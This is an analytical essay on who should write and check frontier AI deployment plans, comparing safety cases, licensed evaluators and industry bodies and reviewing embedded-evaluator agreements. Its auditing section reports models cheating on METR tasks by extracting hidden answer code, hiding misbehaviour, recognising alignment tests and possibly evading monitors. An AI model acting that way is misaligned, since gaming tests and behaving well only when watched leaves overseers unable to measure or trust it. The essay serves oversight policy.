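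The companies' own statements partly support the critics. Anthropic writes in its policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Karnofsky says he wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", because burdensome rules with small benefits turn people against safety work in general. Anthropic openly acknowledges that commercial cost influences its promises, and the disagreement is about how much of that cost it should accept.

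The draft bill that leaked in October made the critics angrier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic then said it would revise the text. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said some of Amodei's ideas about pacing were missing because they were "so new that we are still working on if or how" to turn them into policy. This is the argument from uncertainty again, and it was plausible a month after the essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced and took the draft as a sign of how weak a compromise Anthropic would accept.

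Companies have done some things that money alone does not explain. Anthropic loses sales when it holds back a finished model and when its filters block harmless requests. The November delay fits better with a wish to stay free to change course. Anthropic chose when to start the delay and may decide when to end it, and it promised neither beforehand. A company like this is willing to lose sales for the sake of safety but does not want anyone else to be able to force it to.

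### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations are probably true at once, and which ones apply may vary by company. But some of them would lead to different behaviour, and outsiders will be able to observe some of that behaviour within the next year.

The most direct check would be for embedded evaluators to ask a company for the exact test results that would stop a release. If the company has such figures and shows them in confidence, secrecy or legal caution explains why it has not published them. If the evaluators find that no figures exist, neither explanation holds for that company.

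Companies should become less uncertain as they gain experience. OpenAI can now draw on its results from Astra when it revises its framework. If the new version still sets no pass marks for hacking, the company will find it hard to blame a lack of knowledge.

A company held back mainly by competition should welcome a law that binds its rivals equally, even one with heavy penalties. It could also publish a detailed plan now that would take effect only when such a law did. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry come closest to this, but they ask developers for a "strong argument" and do not specify a test result that would stop a release. The companies' lobbying on penalties and stopping conditions in the bills of 2027 will be better evidence than their essays of whether competition is the main thing holding them back.

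Revenue is harder to separate from competition, because a company that loses customers to a rival also loses revenue. If Anthropic ended its delay early after a rival released a better model, critics and defenders could each claim to have been right. Internal records would help more, since FTC subpoenas or a lawsuit could reveal whether executives who weakened a promise were discussing the danger of falling behind a careless rival or the next quarter's sales.

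## Whether developers or governments should write the deployment plan

A company that wants to stay free to change course is unlikely to write a strict plan for itself. A government could write the plan and make the company follow it, but the government knows much less about the model. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe problems with both approaches. Governments have what they call a technical deficit, because legislators and officials struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements. Industry standards have a democratic deficit, because companies end up deciding questions of risk and fairness that the public should decide.

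Developers and governments could write the deployment plan together. People who want developers to write it generally accept that it needs outside review, and think outsiders can review it well enough. Those who prefer governments generally accept that governments lack expertise, but think they can hire or borrow it.

### The tasks within a plan

Writing a deployment plan involves at least five tasks, and a law can give each to a different party. The examples below are invented and concern a model that is good at hacking.

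| Task | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Set the acceptable risk | Less than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack costing over $1 billion | Authority to decide for the people who would bear the loss |
| Choose the tests | 100 hacking tasks, plus attempts to get around the filters | Knowledge of the model and of how attackers work |
| Choose the safeguards | Filters, vetted customers, monitoring | Knowledge of the model, and freedom to change it quickly |
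| Judge the result | Decide whether a 97% refusal rate keeps the risk below the limit | Technical skill, full access and no stake in the answer |
| Order a halt | Suspend the release until the refusal rate improves | Legal power, and a way for the company to appeal |

Governments already set acceptable levels of risk for industries they could not run themselves, and they do not need to design the equipment to do so. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that a hazardous workplace may impose on a member of the public. Operators must reduce the risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

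The tasks affect one another, though. If a government sets a strict limit on risk but the developer chooses easy tests, the public will bear more risk than the government intended.

### Detailed rules and required outcomes

Under detailed government rules, officials set the acceptable level of risk, list the tests and safeguards, check the results and punish violations. China has partly taken this approach. According to Hadfield and Clark, a Chinese technical standard for generative AI requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions and a library of at least 10,000 keywords. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

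Anyone with access to the model can check those figures, and the standard followed soon after the regulation it supports, so governments can write specific rules quickly. But tests of whether a model refuses forbidden questions are fairly stable, while a list of hacking tests may be out of date within months. A company that passes the official tests also has little reason to look for dangers they don't cover.

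A government can instead require an outcome and leave the method to the developer. For self-driving cars, it might set a maximum accident rate and let each company decide how to meet it. This works because officials can count accidents. For catastrophes that should never happen even once, they would need a substitute they can measure beforehand, such as how often a model succeeds in a staged attack. Choosing a good substitute requires much of the technical knowledge that the government hoped it wouldn't need.

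### Safety cases

With a safety case, the developer writes the plan and has to defend it. The developer lists the hazards, explains its tests and safeguards, and argues that the remaining risk is below the government's limit. The regulator can refuse permission. If the developer changes the system significantly, it has to revise the argument.

Having the developer write the deployment plan and a regulator review it makes good use of what the developer knows, and missing evidence counts against the developer. Companies can also use different safeguards for different models. However, the regulator needs staff who can notice what a long, confidently written plan has left out, which is harder than checking what it contains.

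### Licensed private evaluators

Clark and Hadfield first proposed "regulatory markets" in a preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Private companies and non-profits would do the technical work of regulation, under licence from the government. The later article explains how this could work for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets a required outcome and a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed evaluator.
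2. A government expert group grants licences to evaluators whose methods give "high confidence" that attackers could not use a model to make certain toxins more easily.
3. Each developer chooses a licensed evaluator and pays it. Evaluators compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence fixes the level of safety they must deliver.
4. The government keeps checking the evaluators' work, and can suspend or revoke a licence.

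Hadfield and Clark hope that the prospect of profit will draw engineers and investors into testing, as it has drawn them into building models. They don't think governments can produce that kind of innovation themselves.

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, objects that the government would duplicate the evaluators' work, because it would have to develop and run its own tests to know whether their results were valid. Hadfield and Clark concede that if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, evaluators will not have enough business to compete for. A market for evaluators therefore suits hiring software, which thousands of employers use, better than it suits frontier models.

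American states have begun to try parts of it anyway. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the laws so far. In September 2026, California passed a law under which a state agency will approve evaluators, but developers don't have to use them. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five evaluators. Illinois has gone further and will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. In Congress, the July version of the FRONTIER Act called for an assessment every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department.

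### An industry body under government supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). As Thomas explains, brokerage firms must join it to trade securities, and more than 3,000 have done so. Industry fees pay for its budget of $1.3 billion, but most of its directors must be independent of the industry. FINRA can put a minor rule change into effect at once, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

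Thomas proposes that Congress create a similar body for AI. Every frontier company would have to join and would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors. Engineers on loan from the companies would help write the rules for audits, and a new federal agency would have the final say over rules and penalties. Because the rules would bind every member, a careful company would not lose customers to a careless one. Congress could also protect the members from antitrust claims.

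In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes that companies share each frontier model with a standards body for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually keep some of them secret, so that developers could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

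Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar that month. But a draft order to create one circulated internally and went no further, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The White House Accord of September relies on auditors that each company hires itself.

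### One invented release

Suppose a company has built a model called Kestrel that solves 60 of 100 agreed hacking tasks, above the threshold of 50 for extra scrutiny. With its filters on, Kestrel refuses 97% of forbidden hacking requests. But a company engineer has noticed that the rate falls to 80% when an attacker splits a job into small, harmless-looking steps, a trick that no official test covers.

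| | Safety case | Licensed evaluator | Industry body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable risk? | The government | The government | The body's board, if the supervising agency approves |
| Who writes the tests? | The company | The evaluator | A technical committee that includes engineers from rival companies |
| Who chooses the safeguards? | The company | The company, within the evaluator's requirements | The company, above a minimum set by the body |
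| Who checks? | The regulator's staff | The evaluator, which the government audits | The body's examiners |
| Who can stop the release? | The regulator, by refusing permission | The evaluator, by withholding approval; the government can discipline a lax evaluator | The body, or the agency if the body fails to act |

Under the safety case, the company has to argue that its filters hold up against every likely kind of attack. A good regulator will ask about attacks carried out in small steps and delay the release until the company answers. But Kestrel will go on sale if the regulator doesn't think to ask and the company leaves out the engineer's finding.

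A licensed evaluator might have invented a test for this trick, since better methods help it keep its licence. But the company chose the evaluator and may have picked a cheaper one without such a test.

The industry body has a different advantage. Engineers from rival companies may have seen the trick in their own models, and the committee can add a test for it immediately. But those rivals could also profit from a delay to Kestrel, or they could keep the test easy because their own next models will have to pass it. The SEC has had reason to worry about similar behavior among stockbrokers. In a scandal that broke in 1994, Nasdaq dealers had been avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide. Thomas notes that the SEC then required a more diverse governing board, with seats for the public.

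Under all three arrangements, much depends on whether the engineer's finding reaches someone who can act on it. The law could help by requiring the company to disclose such findings and protecting engineers who report them.

### What Boeing's employees did not pass on

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees.

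The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and that key FAA certification engineers had not known. A House committee found the same year that some employees acting for the FAA had known of safety concerns and failed to pass them on. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure in their role.

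This precedent is a weak argument against letting companies write their own plans, because Boeing would have designed the aircraft under any system. It is sometimes cited as one, but the failure was in assessing the design. People who depended on Boeing for their careers did much of the assessment, and the FAA did not learn of an important change. Hadfield and Clark also blame underfunded government oversight, which inspectors had criticised before the crashes. Congress responded in late 2020 by giving the FAA more control over whom Boeing appoints to assess its aircraft and requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

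The case also points to a risk in Amodei's proposal to regulate AI as the FAA regulates aircraft. The FAA delegated work partly because it lacked the staff to do it all, and an AI regulator would have an even worse shortage of experts.

### What safety cases did for oil rigs and a spy plane

Britain adopted safety cases offshore after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in July 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found in 1990 that government inspections of the platform had been too superficial to test its safety. Cullen recommended requiring operators to submit a safety case for each installation, and moving oversight from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. The government accepted all his recommendations. Because it changed several things at once, later improvements in safety can't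 be credited to safety cases alone.

A safety case can also become a formality. A Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that BAE Systems, which had prepared the safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards open, and that the independent adviser had approved the work without checking it properly. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

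An AI developer that had released ten models without a disaster could easily assume that the eleventh would be safe too. AI safety cases also rest on weaker science than those for oil rigs and aircraft. A regulator should therefore expect to reject some of them because nobody yet has the evidence to complete them.

### Paying the evaluator

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to judge the securities they were selling. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors trusted those ratings. Kalkar and colleagues think the same thing will happen if AI companies choose and pay their own evaluators, and the White House Accord has this weakness.

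Hadfield and Clark propose revoking the licences of lenient evaluators. This should work for self-driving cars, where leniency shows up in the accident figures. But an evaluator that was lenient about biological weapons could keep its licence for years, because most lenient judgments would never lead to an attack.

Kalkar and colleagues would have companies pay for evaluations without choosing their evaluators. The law would require companies to pay fees into a common fund, and an independent administrator would assign each company an evaluator and pay the evaluator from the fund. There are good precedents. American companies that sell shares to the public pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their drugs. Evaluators would no longer compete for customers, and Hadfield and Clark count on that competition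 to improve methods. For frontier models this is a small loss, because there are too few developers to support much of a market.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, are stricter about who defines "safe". They would allow no industry money for that task and would spend companies' contributions on building shared testing equipment. They would also tie several years of funding to guaranteed access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access.

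None of this closes the gap in pay. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply to work there. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and that staff observe a cooling-off period before moving between the two. Such rules reduce the conflict of interest but make it harder to recruit from an already small pool of experts, and government testers would have the same problem.

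### Who may decide what risk is acceptable

Technical experts can end up making political decisions. Hadfield and Clark discuss an international standard on bias in AI that offers statistical measures of unfair treatment. Engineers can calculate how differently a system treats two groups, but they have no mandate to decide which differences are unjust. In other areas, courts and accountable regulators make that decision.

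Their own proposal has a similar flaw. In the bioweapons example, the expert group decides what "high confidence" means. Choosing 90% rather than 99.9% would greatly increase the danger, so in practice the experts would be setting the acceptable risk. An elected legislature, or a minister who answers to it, could set the figure instead and leave the experts to judge whether a model meets it.

An industry body has less claim to make this decision. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) uses the history of finance to argue that such bodies can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Nguyen and colleagues add that the public will not trust a body that examines only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs and privacy.

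Surveys suggest that Americans want outsiders involved. Kalkar and colleagues cite one in which 86% favoured mandatory independent safety standards even if AI developed more slowly. In another, from Fathom, a group that promotes licensed evaluators, 56% trusted independent experts to develop the rules. A legislator could not learn from either survey how much risk people would accept.

### How fast each decision has to be

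Developers can change safeguards fastest, so they should probably remain responsible for them, subject to a minimum standard. An industry body or a group of licensed evaluators could update the tests every few months.

Speed is harder to combine with the power to stop a release. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, describes how this tension changed financial regulation. The 1934 law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early head of the SEC, compared the government's role to keeping a shotgun "behind the door". After failures of self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. More recently, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. An order to withhold Kestrel could cost its maker billions of dollars, so courts would probably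 want a public agency to review it too.

A private body that acts quickly may lack the legal authority to impose its decision, while close supervision could make it as slow as a government agency. To address this, Cato proposes that private organisations develop tests and carry out audits, while a federal agency either decides whether to block a model or promptly reviews any private decision to do so. The law would set deadlines for that review and specify whether a company may use the model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

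This is the most convincing answer to the problem of speed, and Congress could add a short emergency halt. For example, the agency might suspend a release for 14 days on reasonable suspicion, but need much stronger evidence to extend the suspension. Cato also proposes several specialised private bodies, with the federal cybersecurity agency supervising one and the health department another. This division is less convincing for frontier models, because one model can be dangerous in several fields at once.

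### What an international body could take over

Choosing tests is the easiest task to share. If countries used the same hacking tests and reported results in the same way, a regulator in Japan could interpret an American evaluator's results. An international body could keep those tests up to date and check that the people who run them are competent.

Hadfield and Clark doubt that countries will agree on detailed common rules. They point to an attempt to harmonise medical device regulation that began in 1992 and failed after 20 years. They would instead let private evaluators work across borders, with each country licensing those whose methods it trusts. A company could then satisfy Canada and Japan through one evaluator, even if the two countries set different targets.

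A country that sets a poor standard for facial recognition mostly harms its own residents. But a hacking model that one country approves can attack computers in another, so countries can't reasonably set the acceptable risk entirely by themselves. An international body could propose a minimum standard for harms that cross borders, which governments could adopt and exceed if they wish.

Company leaders Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want the US to set the terms for a body with international reach, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be wary of an American body funded by industry, and propose reserving seats for allies from the beginning. Reserved seats would help wealthy allies, but not most of the countries that now have no say.

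National bodies would probably still judge individual models, at least for the most dangerous abilities. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. They suggest publishing a general rating, giving the company the confidential findings, and classifying details that matter to national security. An international body could then collect the ratings without holding the confidential findings or classified details.

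National governments would also keep the power to order a halt, unless they signed a treaty giving it up. An international body could still warn every member that a model had failed the common tests. Each government could then keep the model off its own market, even if the developer's home country had allowed the release.

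## What an auditor could establish

If a model fails the common tests, a government has a solid reason to ban it, because another evaluator can repeat the test and see the same failure. A pass is harder to rely on. The tests may have missed the danger, the company may have changed the model afterwards, or the model may have behaved well because it detected signs of a test. How far an auditor can settle these doubts depends mostly on what the company lets it see.

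### What an audit would examine

Most outside evaluators have worked by sending queries to a nearly finished model, much as a customer would. A company can also give them a version without safeguards, or the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It can share the weights, the billions of internal numbers that make up the model, or checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. It can also let them read its training records and talk to staff.

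| Subject of the audit | What queries alone can show | What a firmer answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | What the model will do for an ordinary user | A version without safeguards, and a chance to train it further on dangerous tasks |
| The model's tendencies, such as deceiving its developer | How it behaves in staged situations | Chain of thought, checkpoints, training records and logs of real use |
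| Safeguards against misuse | Whether a particular attack works | The exact version going on sale, and time to attack it again after each repair |
| Security of the weights | Nothing | Access lists, network plans, staff interviews and permission to attempt a theft |
| Internal use | Nothing | The internal models, logs of what they did, and the employees who use them |
| Whether the company did what it said | Very little | Records made at the time, and staff who are free to talk |

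Even a good evaluator can fail to measure a model's capabilities, which are the easiest subject to test from outside. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, based on the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

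METR trusted none of these figures. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but the evaluation was only partly independent because it had to use the company's numbers.

Some tests are too demanding for most outsiders to run, even with full permission. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, its open model, by training it further. Few organisations outside the big developers could run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the reviewers' comments led the company to change its process. Such a reviewer can find a flaw in the experiment but has to trust the developer's data.

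Only one serious outside examination has covered internal use of AI models at several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. The pilot was voluntary, and xAI did not take part.

### The GPT-5.5 release

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had rated it the best model in the world at individual hacking tasks, so the filters meant to keep ordinary users from using that skill were very important. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets forbidden requests in general past the filters.

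OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI was not able to check the final version before the release. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, complained that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe, though he did not argue that it was dangerous.

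In six hours, AISI gained solid knowledge about a version that OpenAI then changed. To learn whether the repair worked, the institute needed the final version and perhaps another few days, but it could not make OpenAI delay the release for either. A rule could fix this with little added burden. If an auditor broke a safeguard, the company would have to give the same auditor the repaired version and at least as much time as the first attempt took.

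Even under that rule, if the experts had spent six more hours and found nothing, an attacker with six months might still have succeeded. Testing can show that a safeguard fails, but not that it would withstand other attackers or a longer attempt.

### When the model suspects a test

An ordinary machine usually won't behave better during an inspection unless someone designs it to, as Volkswagen's engineers did from about 2009 when they programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. A language model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, since evaluations tend to resemble one another and its training data includes a great deal about them.

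In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, typically by giving it a task and an opportunity to misbehave. The model may have dismissed the idea in some of those cases, or behaved no differently because of it, so the figure does not mean that 96% of the results were false.

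An auditor learns less from a pass if the model can recognise the test. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model would sabotage its developer's work. A harmless model always passes the test, and a saboteur that doesn't recognise the test fails it 80% of the time. If a saboteur would never recognise the test, one pass lowers the suspicion to about 2%. Now suppose, as a worst case, that a saboteur recognises the test 96% of the time and behaves perfectly whenever it does. It then passes 96.8% of the time, and a pass lowers the suspicion only to 9.7%.

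The saboteur's lapses probably aren't random, because a model that recognises one artificial-looking scenario will recognise ninety-nine more like it. If they were random, a hundred passes in a row would bring the suspicion below 1%. An auditor would do better to build a few scenarios that the model cannot tell from real work than to run more artificial ones. Building them usually requires records of real work from inside the company.

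A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is, because it may do things there that it would not do to real people. But an auditor can't assume that this explains bad behavior, since one of the Claude models behind the 2026 break-ins kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR, which studied the model, found this reassuring because monitoring that catches clumsy misbehaviour would probably catch worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to evade detection. That is reasonable, but it means the test settles little by itself, since both good and bad results can be alarming. METR wrote that checking whether models had learned to evade monitors was "impossible to validate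 in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because the check requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Apollo Research, a British group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, made the same case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It pointed out that a misaligned model could do the most harm during internal use, long before an evaluator saw the finished version, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. An evaluator who only tests the model can't tell whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs.

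### The agreements of October and November 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team's six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works on narrower terms with SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

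| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and from the way it builds them | The results of its risk assessments, with no veto for Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer; six people for four months | Two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess | It needs OpenAI's approval to speak to most staff about substance |
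| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is planned | Its own conclusions | The first study covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A report over which it has editorial control | It may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
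| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internal workings during training | Lessons from the work as it proceeds | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI can ask any of the four to remove confidential information or to delay publication. The company's principles for assessors, which Constantin (2026) described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, already included time to fix findings before they became public. A short delay is sensible when a report would reveal a flaw that attackers could still exploit. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix them. Without a fixed limit, though, a company could delay an embarrassing report until the model was no longer in use.

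These terms are a large improvement on earlier ones. In November 2025, OpenAI's standard contract required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing anything, and classed even the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. METR accepted similar terms for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers that its work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability".

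Apollo's assessment is the best designed of the four for dealing with test awareness. It breaks one broad question into four claims that evidence could contradict, as Mowshowitz (2026) sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developer.
2. Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
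4. If a model did reason about subversion, monitors would detect the reasoning.

A model that recognises tests could make the second claim look true when it is false. The evidence for the third claim is logs of internal use, which are harder for the model to falsify because they record it doing real work. The fourth claim matters most for a model that can control what it writes in its reasoning, as OpenAI found Astra could. If the fourth claim fails, logs that show no problems are poor evidence for the third.

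In September, Altman had promised access close to an employee's, and critics doubt that OpenAI has delivered it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees.

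Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved beforehand. If anyone else approaches the team, it must bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything of substance. It cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The limits on publication help keep rumors out of Apollo's reports. But the limits on contact mean that an engineer with a worrying finding must either be on an approved list or let the company know about the conversation. Some people at Boeing who knew of safety concerns did not pass them on, and limits like these would make reporting such concerns harder.

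OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed on a fuller assessment in early 2027. The current pilots concentrate on models in training and in internal use, and none of the four teams is assigned to check how well OpenAI protects its model weights from theft.

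### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's work at Anthropic is the first real trial of deep access. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw internal training measurements, test scores for unreleased models and a private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, and it interviewed researchers. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

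The access let METR check a public statement against a private one, which no outsider with only the public report could have done. In August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic said publicly that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. In its private report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two but allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that models from 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

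METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team held this view, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. One of the main calculations gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the assumed difficulty of the tasks.

Readers would want to see the evidence for a range that wide, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

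Under an earlier arrangement, Anthropic could veto the whole of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it did not remove a word. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. Giving evaluators more access also creates more to redact, so it does not necessarily tell the public more. A government with its own cleared experts could read the full version, and a published summary might then be enough for everyone else.

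Timing was also a problem. METR published its finding about the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it concerned. An audit that took this long would have reported after the end of the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's outline for a law.

### How independent the evaluators are

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety groups have together taken over decisions about acceptable risk that should belong to democratic institutions. They also accuse both of replacing established safety engineering with vaguer methods. If they are right, an evaluator could refuse all payment and still not be independent, because it would share the company's idea of what counts as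 dangerous.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The rules for financial auditors would generally disqualify an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

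Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in a company they assess and should not depend on it for money or operations. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each person Transluce sends. Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI. Financial dependence is therefore less of a problem for these groups than it was for the agencies that rated mortgage securities.

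METR's record answers the personal objection better than any rule. Three weeks after the embedding began, METR contradicted Anthropic on whether a threshold had been crossed, and it told readers how much Anthropic had removed. Khlaaf's objection is harder to answer with METR's record, because when METR and Anthropic agree that a risk is "low", they are using a word that no legislature has defined. METR can avoid this by reporting a probability and letting someone with a mandate decide whether it is acceptable, but nobody yet knows how to calculate that probability well.

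Gyges is right about authority, and METR has never really disputed it. In an earlier note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compared embedded evaluators, have more authority, because a bank cannot make them leave or choose which of their requests to grant.

### What an international auditor would need

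With good access, present methods can show that a model has a dangerous ability, that a safeguard breaks, that a monitor misses misbehaviour, or that a company's public statement is rosier than its private one. They can't show that a dangerous ability is absent or that a model will behave well once it is sure nobody is watching. Inspectors from an international body would face the same limits, and would need several things that no voluntary agreement now provides:

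- **A right of entry.** The OpenAI pilots last weeks or months, and Transluce has to ask for more access as it goes. An inspector would need to come back without an invitation, and to choose which models, logs and employees to see.
- **Power over timing.** The release would have to wait until the inspector had tested the exact version going on sale, with a deadline so that a slow inspector could not block it forever.
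- **A reader for the full report.** Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An international inspector would have to give them to someone outside the company, such as cleared officials in several governments.
- **The same access at every company.** An evaluator who sees a great deal at Anthropic and much less at OpenAI cannot say which is safer, and neither agreement tells anyone about xAI.
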